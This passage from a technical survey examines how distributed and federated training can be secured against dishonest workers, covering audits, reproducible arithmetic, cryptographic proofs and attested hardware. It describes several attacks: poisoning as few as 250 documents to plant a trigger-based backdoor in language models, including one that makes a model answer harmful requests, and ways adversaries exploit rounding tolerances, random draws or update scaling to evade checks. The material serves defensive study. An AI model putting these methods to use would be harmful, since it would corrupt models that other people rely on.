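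With 16 workers, seven of them adversaries, and one auditor, the audit rate p is 1/16 and the auditor is honest with a probability of about 9/16. A given adversary should therefore last about 28 rounds at first. Each ban shrinks the group and raises its honest share, which makes the next ban more likely for each remaining adversary, so removing all seven should take 37 rounds on average. Bans usually came within 150 steps, which is consistent with these estimates but is only a loose upper limit.

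The same calculation gives about 51 rounds for the larger run, but the actual bans took two to three times as long. The calculation covers only the random choice of auditors and targets, so other parts of the system may have caused delays. Operators therefore can't rely on bans coming as quickly as the formula predicts.

### What fails when adversaries are the majority

Honest workers were a majority in all these tests. If BTARD ran in case B, with six adversaries and four honest workers, some of its protections would still work, but others would help the adversaries.

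Recomputation exposes a false update no matter how many workers claim it is correct, and the hashes still bind every worker to the gradient it computed.

Clipped aggregation fails when adversaries are a majority, because CenteredClip only delays the effect of their false updates. As a further safeguard, BTARD has everyone repeat the aggregation of part of the update if more than half of the workers report that the result is too far from their own values. With four honest workers and six adversaries, the honest workers are too few to trigger this check, and the adversaries can trigger it in every round to waste time.

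Honest workers cannot enforce bans when adversaries outnumber them six to four. After an accusation, each honest worker recomputes the gradient and decides for itself whom to ban. The four honest workers will agree, but the six adversaries can keep the guilty worker and ban the accuser. The run then splits in two, and an outsider who follows the majority will take the adversaries' version as the real one. Gorbunov and colleagues warn that even a temporary majority could be enough to ban honest workers.

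The mutual-removal rule would end the run fastest. Four of the six adversaries can each remove one honest worker and be removed with it, which leaves two adversaries and no honest workers. Each mutual removal increases the larger side's share.

The result of the random draw remains unpredictable as long as one honest worker contributes a string, but an adversary can wait to see the other strings and refuse to reveal its own if it dislikes the outcome. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that such influence cannot be made negligible when most participants are dishonest. Their remedy is to ban anyone who refuses and draw again. With one audit per round, an adversary who refuses in order to save an accomplice is banned itself, so refusing does not leave more adversaries in the group. This remedy also depends on a ban that the majority could ignore.

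Even if someone trustworthy enforces the bans, auditing is slower if the auditors come from among the workers, because adversaries will approve one another. A false update then leads to a ban only if the auditor is honest, so an adversary lasts on average for

1/(p · (1 − f/n))

rounds if the share of adversaries stays the same. At an audit rate of 10%, this is 14 rounds in case A and 25 in case B, compared with 10 for a trusted auditor. With nine adversaries among ten workers, it is 100 rounds. In case B, the expected number of adversaries would fall below four after about nine rounds instead of four, since each ban also raises the chance that the next auditor is honest.

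### What a trusted auditor restores

In case B, a trusted auditor can check updates without consulting the workers. It secretly picks updates after they arrive, recomputes them and tells the server whom to ban. The server must also be trustworthy, because it excludes the banned workers and combines the remaining updates. The mutual-removal rule is then unnecessary, because workers send everything to the server, which can detect missing or mismatched data itself.

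The auditor needs less computing power than all the workers combined. One machine as fast as a worker can recompute one update per round, which gives an audit rate of 10% with ten workers. With 100 workers, the same machine can audit only 1% of updates, and an adversary lasts 100 rounds on average before being caught. To keep the rate constant, the operator has to add auditing machines as the number of workers grows.

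If the operator has only a weak machine, workers can do the audits and the machine can settle disputes. An honest auditor's accusation then succeeds no matter how many workers dispute it. Adversaries can still approve one another's updates, so in case B they initially last an average of 25 rounds instead of 10.

The audit draw could depend on a random number that no worker controls, such as the result of a public lottery held after the workers have broadcast their hashes. Adversaries could then neither predict the draw nor force a new one, and anyone could check later that the operator had not favoured particular workers. But fair random numbers do not make auditors honest, so they don't replace a trusted auditor or referee.

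Even a trusted auditor cannot stop attackers from returning. If all six adversaries came back under new names immediately after each ban, the honest workers in case B would never gain a majority. A trial period for newcomers, like the one Gorbunov and colleagues require, would help. If newcomers must pass ten audits and are audited in 10% of rounds, the trial takes 100 rounds on average. An adversary could then cheat for about ten rounds before its next ban, so it would be active only 9% of the time. On average, fewer than one of the six would be attacking the four honest workers.

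The auditor must also avoid banning honest workers. Suppose differences in rounding between machines made 1% of honest updates fail an audit. At an audit rate of 10%, an honest worker would have a one in 1,000 chance of being banned each round, and after 1,000 rounds the auditor would have banned about 63% of the honest workers.

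## Making a recomputed update comparable

An honest worker and an honest auditor can start from the same model, batch and random seed and still get slightly different updates, because different processors round numbers at different points in a calculation. Two updates that differ in a single bit have different hashes, so an auditor that recomputed updates on a different kind of processor and compared hashes would ban nearly every honest worker the first time it checked them.

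### Where the differences come from

A computer stores a number in a fixed number of bits and rounds off whatever does not fit. One common 16-bit format has a maximum of 65,504, and near that maximum it can represent only multiples of 32. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, use this format to show that the order of addition matters. Their example is the sum

65,504 − 65,504 + 1.

A machine that computes 65,504 − 65,504 + 1 from left to right gets 0 + 1 = 1. One that combines the last two terms first gets −65,503, rounds it to −65,504 and ends with 0.

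Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a sum of many products. A graphics processor (GPU) splits this sum among many small units and combines the parts in an order that depends on its design. Badash and colleagues worked out the order used in Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices fastest. In the A100 generation, the cores add eight products to the running total and then another eight. In the newer H100 generation, they add all 16 at once and keep one more bit of precision.

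*Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. Many processors can compute a · b + c either as one fused operation, which rounds once, or as a multiplication followed by an addition, which rounds twice. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, the fused operation gives 0.0001 for 1.01 · 1.01 − 1.02. The separate operations give 0, because the product 1.0201 is rounded to 1.02 before the subtraction.

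Apple's GPUs also replace extremely small numbers with zero, while Nvidia's keep them by default. Random numbers cause a much larger mismatch, because each manufacturer's generator produces a different sequence from the same seed. If the training method shuffles data or randomly switches off parts of the network, the two machines will do different calculations from the first step.

Rounding differences start small but grow during training. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU, using the same software, seed and data order, with the software's deterministic settings switched on. The models' parameters still drifted further apart as training went on. Such models can have the same overall accuracy but give different answers to individual questions.

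Repeating the training on the same type of GPU gave identical results. An operator can therefore avoid most of the problem by keeping one auditing machine for each type of GPU in the run and requiring deterministic settings. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reports that these settings cause a small slowdown, 1.6% to 8.2% for a language model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s. In a run where every worker needs the same processor, as in Covenant-72B, one kind of auditing machine could be enough. A volunteer project with dozens of kinds of hardware would need a different solution.

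### Accepting small differences

The auditor can accept any update that is close enough to its own. Proof-of-learning, proposed by Jia and colleagues in 2021, takes this approach. The trainer saves the model's parameters at intervals during training. A verifier later picks some intervals, usually those in which the parameters changed most, and repeats the training from one saved model to the next. It accepts the record if its result is within a set distance of the saved one. Later researchers showed that dishonest trainers could forge records that pass these checks.

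Any tolerance leaves room for cheating, because it must be at least as large as the biggest difference between honest machines' results. Suppose honest results in case B differ by up to 0.002 and the auditor accepts differences of that size. Each of the six adversaries can then shift its update by 0.002 in every round without risking a ban. This moves the average of all ten updates by 0.0012, and over 10,000 rounds the shifts add up to 12 honest steps in a direction the adversaries choose.

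That is still far better than the median can guarantee, since colluding adversaries in case A could shift the median by 0.1 per round. If the operator mainly fears that adversaries will stop the model from learning, a narrow tolerance may be enough. Backdoors are a greater worry, because nobody has shown how small a consistent change must be to be harmless. Badash and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that treat hardware differences as too small to matter. Such methods may work well in ordinary use, but they have no guarantee against someone who exploits the differences.

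The tolerance also has to grow with the length of the computation. If an update covers 30 training steps, as in Covenant-72B, the results from honest machines can diverge over all 30. Checking each step separately would keep the tolerance small, but the worker would have to save its parameters after every step.

Hashes cannot replace the saved parameters when the check allows a tolerance, because they do not show how close two results are. Srivastava and colleagues put proof-of-learning's storage needs at 2.78 gigabytes per step for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, a small language model. The referee's search for the first differing step also does not work with a tolerance, because it compares hashes.

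### Recording how numbers were rounded

Srivastava and colleagues found a way for different GPUs to reach exactly the same result. Each GPU calculates with more precision than the final model needs and rounds after each layer. Before rounding, the results differ only in the last few digits, and rounding usually removes these differences.

Rounding fails when a value lies almost exactly halfway between two representable numbers. In one of their examples, the machines add 10.02, 13.1628132 and 0.2 to get about 23.3828132. The nearest numbers in the 16-bit format are 23.375 and 23.390625. Their midpoint, 23.3828125, is less than a millionth away from the sum. The order in which a machine adds the numbers therefore decides whether it rounds up or down.

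To prevent this, the worker logs "up", "down" or "ignore" for each value it rounds. "Ignore" means the value was so close to a representable number that both machines would round it the same way. The auditor repeats the calculation and follows the log whenever its own result is near a midpoint. Its final parameters then match the worker's bit for bit, so the two can compare hashes.

The method gave identical results on all pairs of the three GPU types, both for GPT-2 and for an image network with 23 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the worker and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. Both computed in 64-bit precision, so an operator who would otherwise train in 16 bits would probably be slowed down much more.

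The log takes up about 20 megabytes per training step for a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and 512 tokens per step. Arun and colleagues, who compare this method with their own, mistakenly attribute the figure to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The log grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so an update based on 12 million tokens would need about 460 gigabytes even for a model this small. The worker could keep the log on its own disk and send it only if the auditor asks, but would still have to write the whole log.

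Nearly all of the log is unnecessary, because the auditor had to correct its rounding only about 20 to 25 times per step, out of many millions of recorded values. Predicting which values will need correction could make the log far smaller.

An adversary can also lie in the log. If 20 values in a step are close enough to a midpoint for the auditor to follow the log, the adversary can choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, slightly different results. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this choice is not enough to insert a particular backdoor, since all the results come from the correct data and differ only in rounding. They leave a full analysis of such manipulation to later work. Arun and colleagues add that the method assumes hardware errors always stay in the extra digits, which nobody has guaranteed.

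### Fixing the order of every operation

RepOps, a software library from the company Gensyn, makes every machine perform the same operations in the same order. Arun and colleagues built it so that honest workers in their dispute protocol would always agree.

In matrix multiplication, for example, a processor computes the entry in row i and column j of the result by multiplying each number in row i of the first matrix by the corresponding number in column j of the second and adding up the products. RepOps lets a GPU compute many entries at once, because they do not affect one another, but it makes the GPU always add the products within each entry from first to last. This slows the GPU somewhat, because it can no longer split a long sum among idle units.

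Donaghy and colleagues, also at Gensyn, used a later version to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. In September 2026 the company released the model, its training data and code, and software that lets anyone repeat a training step on a single Nvidia GPU, Apple computer or ordinary processor.

For results to match on all of these, the library has to follow the least capable one. Apple's GPUs turn very small numbers into zero, so RepOps does the same everywhere. It never uses the fused operation. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so the way a machine divides up the work doesn't change it.

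On a cluster, the order of the training text normally depends on how many GPUs share it, so Open-1B defines a single sequence of text passages before assigning any of them. With R GPUs, passage m goes to GPU m mod R. A single device can later process the same passages one after another.

The GPUs must also add their gradients in a fixed order. In Open-1B, each machine has eight GPUs and adds their gradients from first to last. The machines then add their sums in pairs, and add the results in pairs, until one total is left. A single device repeats these additions in the same order. It needs to keep only a few partial sums at a time, and can move them to disk when memory runs short.

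The original training used 48 H100s for about 28 days and took 80,957 steps. A typical step took the cluster 28 seconds, so at the same per-GPU speed, one H100 would need about 22 minutes to repeat a step and about 3.7 years to repeat the entire run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check a few steps each. It publishes the full state of the model only every 100 steps, so a volunteer who wants to check a step in between may first have to repeat the steps since the last published state. Repeating 100 steps would take about a day and a half on one H100.

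### What reproducible arithmetic costs

The published figures for RepOps's overhead look contradictory. Arun and colleagues report an overhead of around 60% for a billion-parameter language model, while Donaghy and colleagues report that Open-1B trained five to seven times more slowly than it would have with ordinary software. The next table expresses both as slowdown factors, so 1.67 means 67% more time.

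| Model and precision | Hardware | Compared with | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, 32-bit | one A100 | 32-bit PyTorch | 1.67 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters, 32-bit | one T4 (an older, smaller GPU) | 32-bit PyTorch | 4.7 |
| DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, 32-bit | one A100 | 32-bit PyTorch | 4.1 |
| Open-1B, 16-bit | 8 H100s | compiled 16-bit PyTorch | 12.2 |
| Open-1B, 8-bit | 8 H100s | compiled 16-bit PyTorch | 6.8 |
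| Open-1B, 8-bit | 48 H100s | compiled 16-bit PyTorch | 5.2 |
| Open-1B, 8-bit, with a hash after every step | 48 H100s | compiled 16-bit PyTorch | 6.7 |

PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, runs faster when compiled. The two teams compared RepOps with very different versions of it, which probably explains most of the gap. The tensor cores that Badash and colleagues studied take 8-bit or 16-bit inputs, and for some calculations they are at least ten times as fast as a GPU's general-purpose units. Normal 32-bit training mostly doesn't use them, so the A100 tests compared RepOps with a slow version of PyTorch. If that version had been ten times as fast, the slowdown would have been about 17 instead of 1.67. Training includes other work besides matrix multiplication, so the measured 12.2 is in the expected range. Neither team tested both versions on the same machine,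 so this is a rough estimate.

Tensor cores are hard to use reproducibly because different generations add 16-bit products in different ways. Whole numbers avoid this problem because their sum is exact as long as it fits in the available bits, so the order of addition does not matter. Arithmetic on 8-bit whole numbers can therefore use tensor cores and still give identical results everywhere. It made Open-1B's reproducible training 1.8 times as fast as the 16-bit version on eight GPUs.

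This lowered the model's quality. By the end, its training loss was about 0.2 higher than in a 16-bit run with the same data and design, so it typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability.

The measured slowdown falls from a factor of 6.8 to 5.2 as the cluster grows because ordinary PyTorch loses more speed on the slow network between the machines. With a faster network, it might have stayed closer to 6.8. The 5.2 figure also excludes hashing, which took about six seconds per step. Gensyn's actual run hashed after every step, so 6.7 is the better estimate of its slowdown. Ordinary software could have processed the same text on the same GPUs in about four days instead of 28.

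Gensyn developed the library, and its staff took part in both sets of measurements. The company has little reason to exaggerate how slow its product is, so the higher figures are fairly credible, but an independent test could show whether better engineering would reduce them. Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove nearly all of the hashing overhead by computing the hashes on the GPU.

For an operator who would otherwise use compiled 16-bit software, reproducible arithmetic takes 6.7 times the normal compute, so the 67% overhead figure doesn't apply. Every worker has to use this arithmetic for every update, while random audits cover only a small share of them, so the arithmetic would add far more compute than the audits. Matching the type of GPU adds only a few percent, so an operator who can do that has little reason to use arithmetic that is reproducible across all hardware.

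### Imitating the worker's GPU

The auditor could do the extra work instead. Badash and colleagues let the worker train normally and wrote a program that imitates the tensor cores of the worker's GPU on an ordinary processor. The auditor needs to know only which GPU the worker used.

Nvidia does not publish all the details of its tensor cores, so the team deduced them from test calculations. In one test, they had an A100-generation GPU add 1, −1 and a very small number, 2⁻ᶜ. The correct answer is 2⁻ᶜ, but if the GPU keeps too few digits, the small number disappears before the other two cancel. By raising c until the answer changed, they found that the GPU keeps 24 binary digits. Other tests showed the order of addition and that the GPU cuts off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

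The program matched the GPUs bit for bit in 100,000 random multiplications of small matrices and in multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. It covers three generations of Nvidia GPUs. Badash and colleagues have not yet used it to repeat a whole model's training, which would also require knowing the exact order in which the worker's software combines small blocks of a large matrix.

Ordinary processors are much slower than GPUs, so an auditor using them would need many to keep up with a large run. But if the auditor checks only 1% of updates, the audit would add just 20% to the cost of the run even if recomputing an update costs 20 times as much as the original calculation. If this approach can be extended to complete models, it could cost much less than slowing down every worker.

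### Proving that an update is correct

A cryptographic proof removes the need to repeat the computation. The worker commits to its data by sending a hash of it. It then computes the update and produces a proof that the update follows from the committed data, the current model and the agreed program. The server can check the proof in a fraction of a second. A worker that made a mistake anywhere has practically no chance of producing a proof that passes.

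A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the data secret. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of banks that jointly train a model to detect money laundering. Each bank could prove that it trained correctly without revealing its customers' transactions, although the proof would not show that the transactions are real.

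Every update has its own proof, so the method works with any share of adversaries. In case B, the server would reject the six false updates and use the other four. The method doesn't need a second honest worker or an auditor with the same hardware.

These systems also avoid the rounding problem, because they turn the whole computation into equations between whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that the proof then covers a slightly different computation from the one the GPU performed. This difference matters to a regulator who wants to know how a company trained an existing model, but it matters less in shared training, where the server could use the whole-number result as the update if it is accurate enough.

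The obstacle is that producing a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation itself, according to Arun and colleagues. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of 500,000 times for training. The 15-minute proof of a single training step, mentioned earlier, came from a 2024 system called Kaizen. According to Srivastava and colleagues, that test used a simplified image network with 10 million parameters and only 16 images per step, although Arun and colleagues imply that the network had 125 million parameters. Proving a training step for a large model therefore takes longer than the 15-minute figure suggests.

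Newer systems handle much larger models by proving less. Many cover only a form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that one such system, VeriLoRA, takes about 250 seconds per step with a 13-billion-parameter model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds for a step with 2,048 tokens, depending on the size of the added matrices. A laptop can check the proof of one step in about 8 milliseconds and a combined proof for 10,000 steps in 132 milliseconds.

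*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of proving how it was trained. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the trainer proves how well the model does on them without revealing its parameters. Because the auditor chooses the texts only after the commitment, the trainer cannot adapt the model to them.

| System | What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
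|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step of a small image network | 15 to 22 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One LoRA step, 13 billion parameters | about 250 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | One LoRA step with 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model, 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters | 41 to 59 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | One test of a finished model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds |

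The times for zkLLMPoT come from measurements of the main operations rather than complete proofs. Such a proof would let a server test a model it cannot see. However, it would miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, as would scoring updates against trusted data.

None of these results makes it practical to prove ordinary updates to a large language model. An update in the Covenant-72B run covers 5,760 sequences of 2,048 tokens. At 17 seconds per sequence, a proof would take about 27 hours on one machine, even if full updates to a 72-billion-parameter model took no longer to prove per sequence than the LoRA steps did. Liang and colleagues also conclude that proving every step of language-model training is impractical with current techniques.

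Computing proofs could become practical if the worker had to produce them only for a random sample of its work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed such a system in June 2026. During training, the trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results, and independent devices record the traffic between its machines. The auditor later picks a step, and the trainer has to prove, without revealing the data or the model to the auditor, that randomly chosen parts of the calculation match what it published.

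The system's designers estimate that it would slow training by 2% to 10%, mostly because the GPUs would need deterministic settings. This estimate excludes the computation needed to produce the proofs. Nobody has built the system. The designers list 13 unsolved problems and expect a working version to take about three years. They designed it for a single data centre, so it would need further work before strangers could use it to train a model over the internet.

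### Relying on attested hardware

A worker can also run the training program in a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed area that Google uses for its keyboard models. The processor uses a key built in by its manufacturer to sign a statement of which program it is running. If the program signs each update together with a hash of the batch and the starting model, the server can check that the approved program produced the update. Nobody has to repeat the computation, so rounding differences do not matter and the data can stay private.

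Attestation requires the server to trust that the manufacturer made a secure chip and that nobody has extracted its key, whereas a cryptographic proof relies on mathematics that anyone can examine. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who gets the key from even one GPU destroys the guarantee. The attacker could then sign any false update as though the approved program had produced it.

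This risk is greater when adversaries own the machines. Google's sealed areas are in its own data centres, and the public has to trust that the company has not tampered with them. In an open run, an adversary has the processor at home and can spend months attacking it. The operator would also have to exclude everyone whose hardware lacks the feature.

For large models, attestation is still much closer to practical use than cryptographic proofs. Nvidia's H100 already supports it, with some loss of speed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider existing chips unsuitable for international agreements because a handful of companies control the designs. They estimate that hardware built for verification would take six to ten years. A company that already trusts its chip supplier may not need to wait for it. If the company's training data are public, it can also recompute a random sample of the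 attested updates, which would eventually expose a worker that signs false ones with a stolen key.

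## What recomputation cannot catch

An audit shows that an update follows from a particular model, batch and random seed, but not that the batch is sound. Suppose the six adversaries in case B mislabel all their photographs, compute their gradients correctly and get −1.0. An auditor who repeats the calculation on the same mislabelled photographs gets the same result, bit for bit, and has no reason to ban anyone. A cryptographic proof or an attested processor would also confirm these six updates.

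### When a public rule chooses the data

If the training data are public, the operator can assign data to the workers instead of letting them choose, as BTARD does with its public seed. A worker who computes on other data then fails the audit. The six adversaries would have to use the assigned photographs with their correct labels, so their gradients would be close to 1.0.

Open-1B applies the same idea to a whole language model. Donaghy and colleagues derive the order of the training text from one seed and a published list of files. One random number generator picks which source (web pages, code, mathematics and so on) supplies the next document. Other generators shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file. The program then joins the documents into one stream and cuts it into passages of 4,097 tokens. Anyone with the seed and the list can work out which passages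 belong to a given training step. As in BTARD, the seed should come from a draw that no worker controls.

Such a rule fixes which documents the workers use, but not what the documents contain. An attacker who gets text into the public collection can poison the run without joining it. Honest workers will compute gradients from the poisoned text, and those gradients will pass every audit because recomputing them gives the same result.

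In federated learning, the data stay on the phones, so the server cannot choose which data each phone trains on. A phone could publish a hash of its data before training, but this would only stop it from changing the data later.

### How few documents are enough

Earlier research usually described a poisoning attack by the share of the training data it needed, such as 0.1%, which is a very large amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

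The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in total, including repetitions and variations in the amount of clean text.

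The attack failed with 100 documents and worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not noticeably weaken the attack.

Reading a random sample of the data would be very unlikely to reveal so few poisoned documents. If ordinary documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text contains about 155 million documents, of which about one in 620,000 is poisoned. Someone who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one. An automatic filter could easily catch random tokens, but a backdoor written in normal prose would be harder to find.

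The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that normally refuses harmful requests, to answer them when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

These behaviours were simple, and the experiments did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a language model into an assistant. In another test, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this backdoor. The figure of 250 is therefore evidence only about planting a backdoor.

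The result carries over to distributed training, although all these models were trained without adversarial workers. If each worker computes one gradient on a batch of the same size, the average of their gradients equals the gradient on all the batches combined, so a poisoned document in one worker's batch has the same effect as one in a shared collection. If workers choose their own data, one adversary among 1,000 workers could add one poisoned document to its batch each round and reach 250 documents after 250 rounds.

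That adversary is only 0.1% of the workers, and its updates would probably look ordinary because the rest of each batch is genuine. Spreading the poisoned documents across batches may even help the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, and they suspect that a model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data for the attack to work. A median might suppress the effect of a single document, but it would also suppress rare honest text. The comparison is only approximate if workers take many steps before they report.

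### When plain averaging beats a robust rule

An adversary who computes honestly on false labels cannot send just any vector, and this limits the damage to the model's overall accuracy. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* bases its case for the plain mean on a comparison of two distances:

- ξ is the largest distance between an honest worker's gradient and the average honest gradient.
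- A is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and that same average.

A has no limit if an adversary can send anything. If the adversary can only falsify labels, the paper proves that for softmax regression, a simple classifier, A cannot exceed 2√K times the length of a worker's average input, where K is the number of classes. The same formula limits ξ. If each honest worker has photographs of only one class, ξ comes close to this limit too, so the poisoned gradients are hardly more unusual than the honest ones.

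In that situation, the error that remains after long training, measured as the squared length of the true gradient, is proportional to

(f/n)² · ξ² for the plain mean, and (f/(n − 2f))² · ξ² for the trimmed mean.

These factors are 0.010 and 0.016 with 10 adversaries among 100 workers, and 0.20 and 20 with 45 adversaries. The paper also proves that no method can beat the plain mean by more than a constant factor unless the honest workers are known.

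The bound for the plain mean holds for any share of adversaries below 100%, but the error can still be large. In case B, the poisoned gradients of −1.0 are 2 away from the honest average. They shift the mean by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, to −0.2, so the model learns the false labels.

Each experiment had ten workers, and in most experiments one worker had false labels. In the test below, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits, and the poisoned worker changed each label b to 9 − b. LFighter, a defence designed for this attack, sorts the workers' gradients into two clusters and discards the smaller, denser one.

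| How much workers' data differ | Mean, no false labels | Mean, attacked | Trimmed mean, no false labels | Trimmed mean, attacked | LFighter, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Strongly | 94% | 83% | 91% | 81% | 94% |
| Very strongly | 94% | 83% | 85% | 75% | 94% |
| Almost completely | 95% | 85% | 80% | 73% | 82% |

The plain mean did at least as well as the trimmed mean in every row. In the last row, the attack lowered the plain mean's accuracy by 9.5 points and the trimmed mean's by 7.5, but the trimmed mean still finished lower because it had already lost 15 points before the attack by discarding honest updates. LFighter did much better than both in the two middle rows, so the paper's claim that its experiments fully support the theory is too strong. The plain mean was also noticeably worse than the robust rules in a softmax regression test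 where all workers had similar data.

In networks without a server, the arrangement of the connections matters as well. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show that the error of a robust rule depends on the largest share of poisoned workers in any honest worker's neighbourhood, while the error of a weighted mean depends on their share of the whole network. They expect the weighted mean to win if data differ strongly and at least one of three conditions holds:

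- The poisoned share of the whole network is smaller than the largest poisoned share in any neighbourhood.
- The honest workers are connected to one another only through poisoned ones.
- The honest workers have few connections among themselves, and some have a large share of poisoned neighbours.

One of their test networks connects nine honest workers in a line and links all nine to one poisoned worker. The poisoned share is 10% overall but one third for a worker at the end of the line, which combines only three models: its own, its honest neighbour's and the poisoned one. The squares of these shares differ by a factor of 11. When each worker had different classes of data, the weighted mean was the most accurate method on this network, and several robust rules lost a lot of accuracy. Robust rules did better when all workers had similar data.

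In another network, the poisoned worker sat in the middle of a line and separated the honest workers. A robust rule that ignores the poisoned worker stops information from passing between the two sides, while a weighted mean lets it through. The weighted mean works here only because the poisoned worker passes on its neighbours' models honestly. An adversary who can send anything could use the same position to mislead both sides.

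These results are consistent with those on language models, because Peng and colleagues measure overall accuracy, which a backdoor does not need to reduce. A plain mean may therefore be reasonable against clumsy or careless labelling, but it does not protect against 250 carefully written documents.

### What a server can check when the data are private

A server can restrict updates without inspecting the data used to compute them. It could score each update on trusted data held by the server, but secure aggregation prevents such scoring because it reveals only the sum of the updates. Any check on a single phone's update then has to work without revealing that update.

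*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) adds a proof of size to each encrypted update. The phone sends a commitment for every number in the update, which binds the phone to that number without revealing it. Commitments can be added together, so they work with a protocol that reveals only a sum. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof that the update's length, or each number in it, is below a limit. The server excludes updates without a valid proof.

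Limiting the length of each update vector stops the simplest backdoor attack. In one test, a server drew 30 participants per round to train a digit classifier. A single attacker planted a backdoor in one round by multiplying its update by 30 to cancel the effect of averaging. A length limit prevented this, even when the attacker used methods designed to work within the limit. Without a limit, an attacker selected in every round could keep a backdoor working on more than 95% of its targets. A tighter limit prevented this too and hardly affected normal accuracy.

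Those backdoors targeted common inputs, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to read as ones. Honest participants have plenty of ordinary sevens, so their updates keep correcting the error. Lycklama and colleagues found that limits on update size were much less effective against backdoors on rare inputs, such as sevens with a crossbar or aircraft in one airline's colours. Few honest updates correct errors on these inputs.

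Each proof in RoFL does not depend on the other participants, so even a majority of adversaries cannot forge one. But the limit protects the model only if adversaries are few, and Lycklama and colleagues assume they make up less than 5% of the participants in each round. In case B, a limit of 1.3 would admit all ten updates.

EIFFeL, a 2022 system, can enforce checks besides a size limit. Participants help verify one another's updates, so more than two thirds of them must be honest. In *GISKARD*, Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) class EIFFeL's checks as heuristics, unlike rules such as the median, which have a proven limit on their error. An update computed honestly from false data can pass any check that does not test for its particular effect.

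BaFFLe, a method from 2020, checks the combined model instead of individual updates, so it works with secure aggregation. The server sends the new model to a group of participants, who test it on their own private data and compare its mistakes with those of earlier models. If enough of them object, the server discards the round. Testing on private data helps because the examples are more varied than a small trusted sample and the attacker doesn't know them.

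The number of objections needed to discard a round must be higher than the number of adversaries, or they could block every round. It must also be no higher than the number of honest testers, so that they can discard a bad round on their own. With three adversaries among ten testers, any threshold from four to seven meets both conditions. With six adversaries, the threshold would have to be at least seven and at most four, which is impossible. The method therefore needs an honest majority among the testers. Even then, honest testers can detect a backdoor only if enough of them have examples it affects, so the method misses a backdoor whose trigger appears in nobody's data.

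In a network without a server, each worker can judge its neighbours. In *Beyond Passive Aggregation*, Pan and Tang (2026) have workers test neighbours' models with secret, randomly generated inputs. The workers look for abnormal uncertainty in the answers, for answers that change too much when the input changes slightly, and for internal units that react unusually strongly. They then give more weight to neighbours that have done well in these tests. To save computation, only some workers run tests, preferably well-connected ones.

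Each worker relies on its own tests rather than a vote, so the tests remain valid even if most of its neighbours are adversaries. But random inputs will rarely contain the backdoor's trigger, so the tests rely on the backdoor also disturbing the model's other behaviour. An attacker who expects such tests can train the backdoored model to behave normally on similar inputs, although the attacker cannot know the exact ones. Each worker must also see its neighbours' models, which gives up the privacy that secure aggregation provides.

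The last option is to run attested training code on the phone. The server can then verify that the approved program computed the update, no matter what share of the phones adversaries control. But an attacker can still feed the program false data by typing false messages or taking misleading photos.

Attested code can still limit how much data each phone contributes. If the program accepted only one document per phone, an attacker who needed 250 poisoned documents would need 250 phones. That is a small number in a service with a million users, but the attacker would have to obtain real devices instead of copying a file 250 times.

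### Comparing updates that nobody may see

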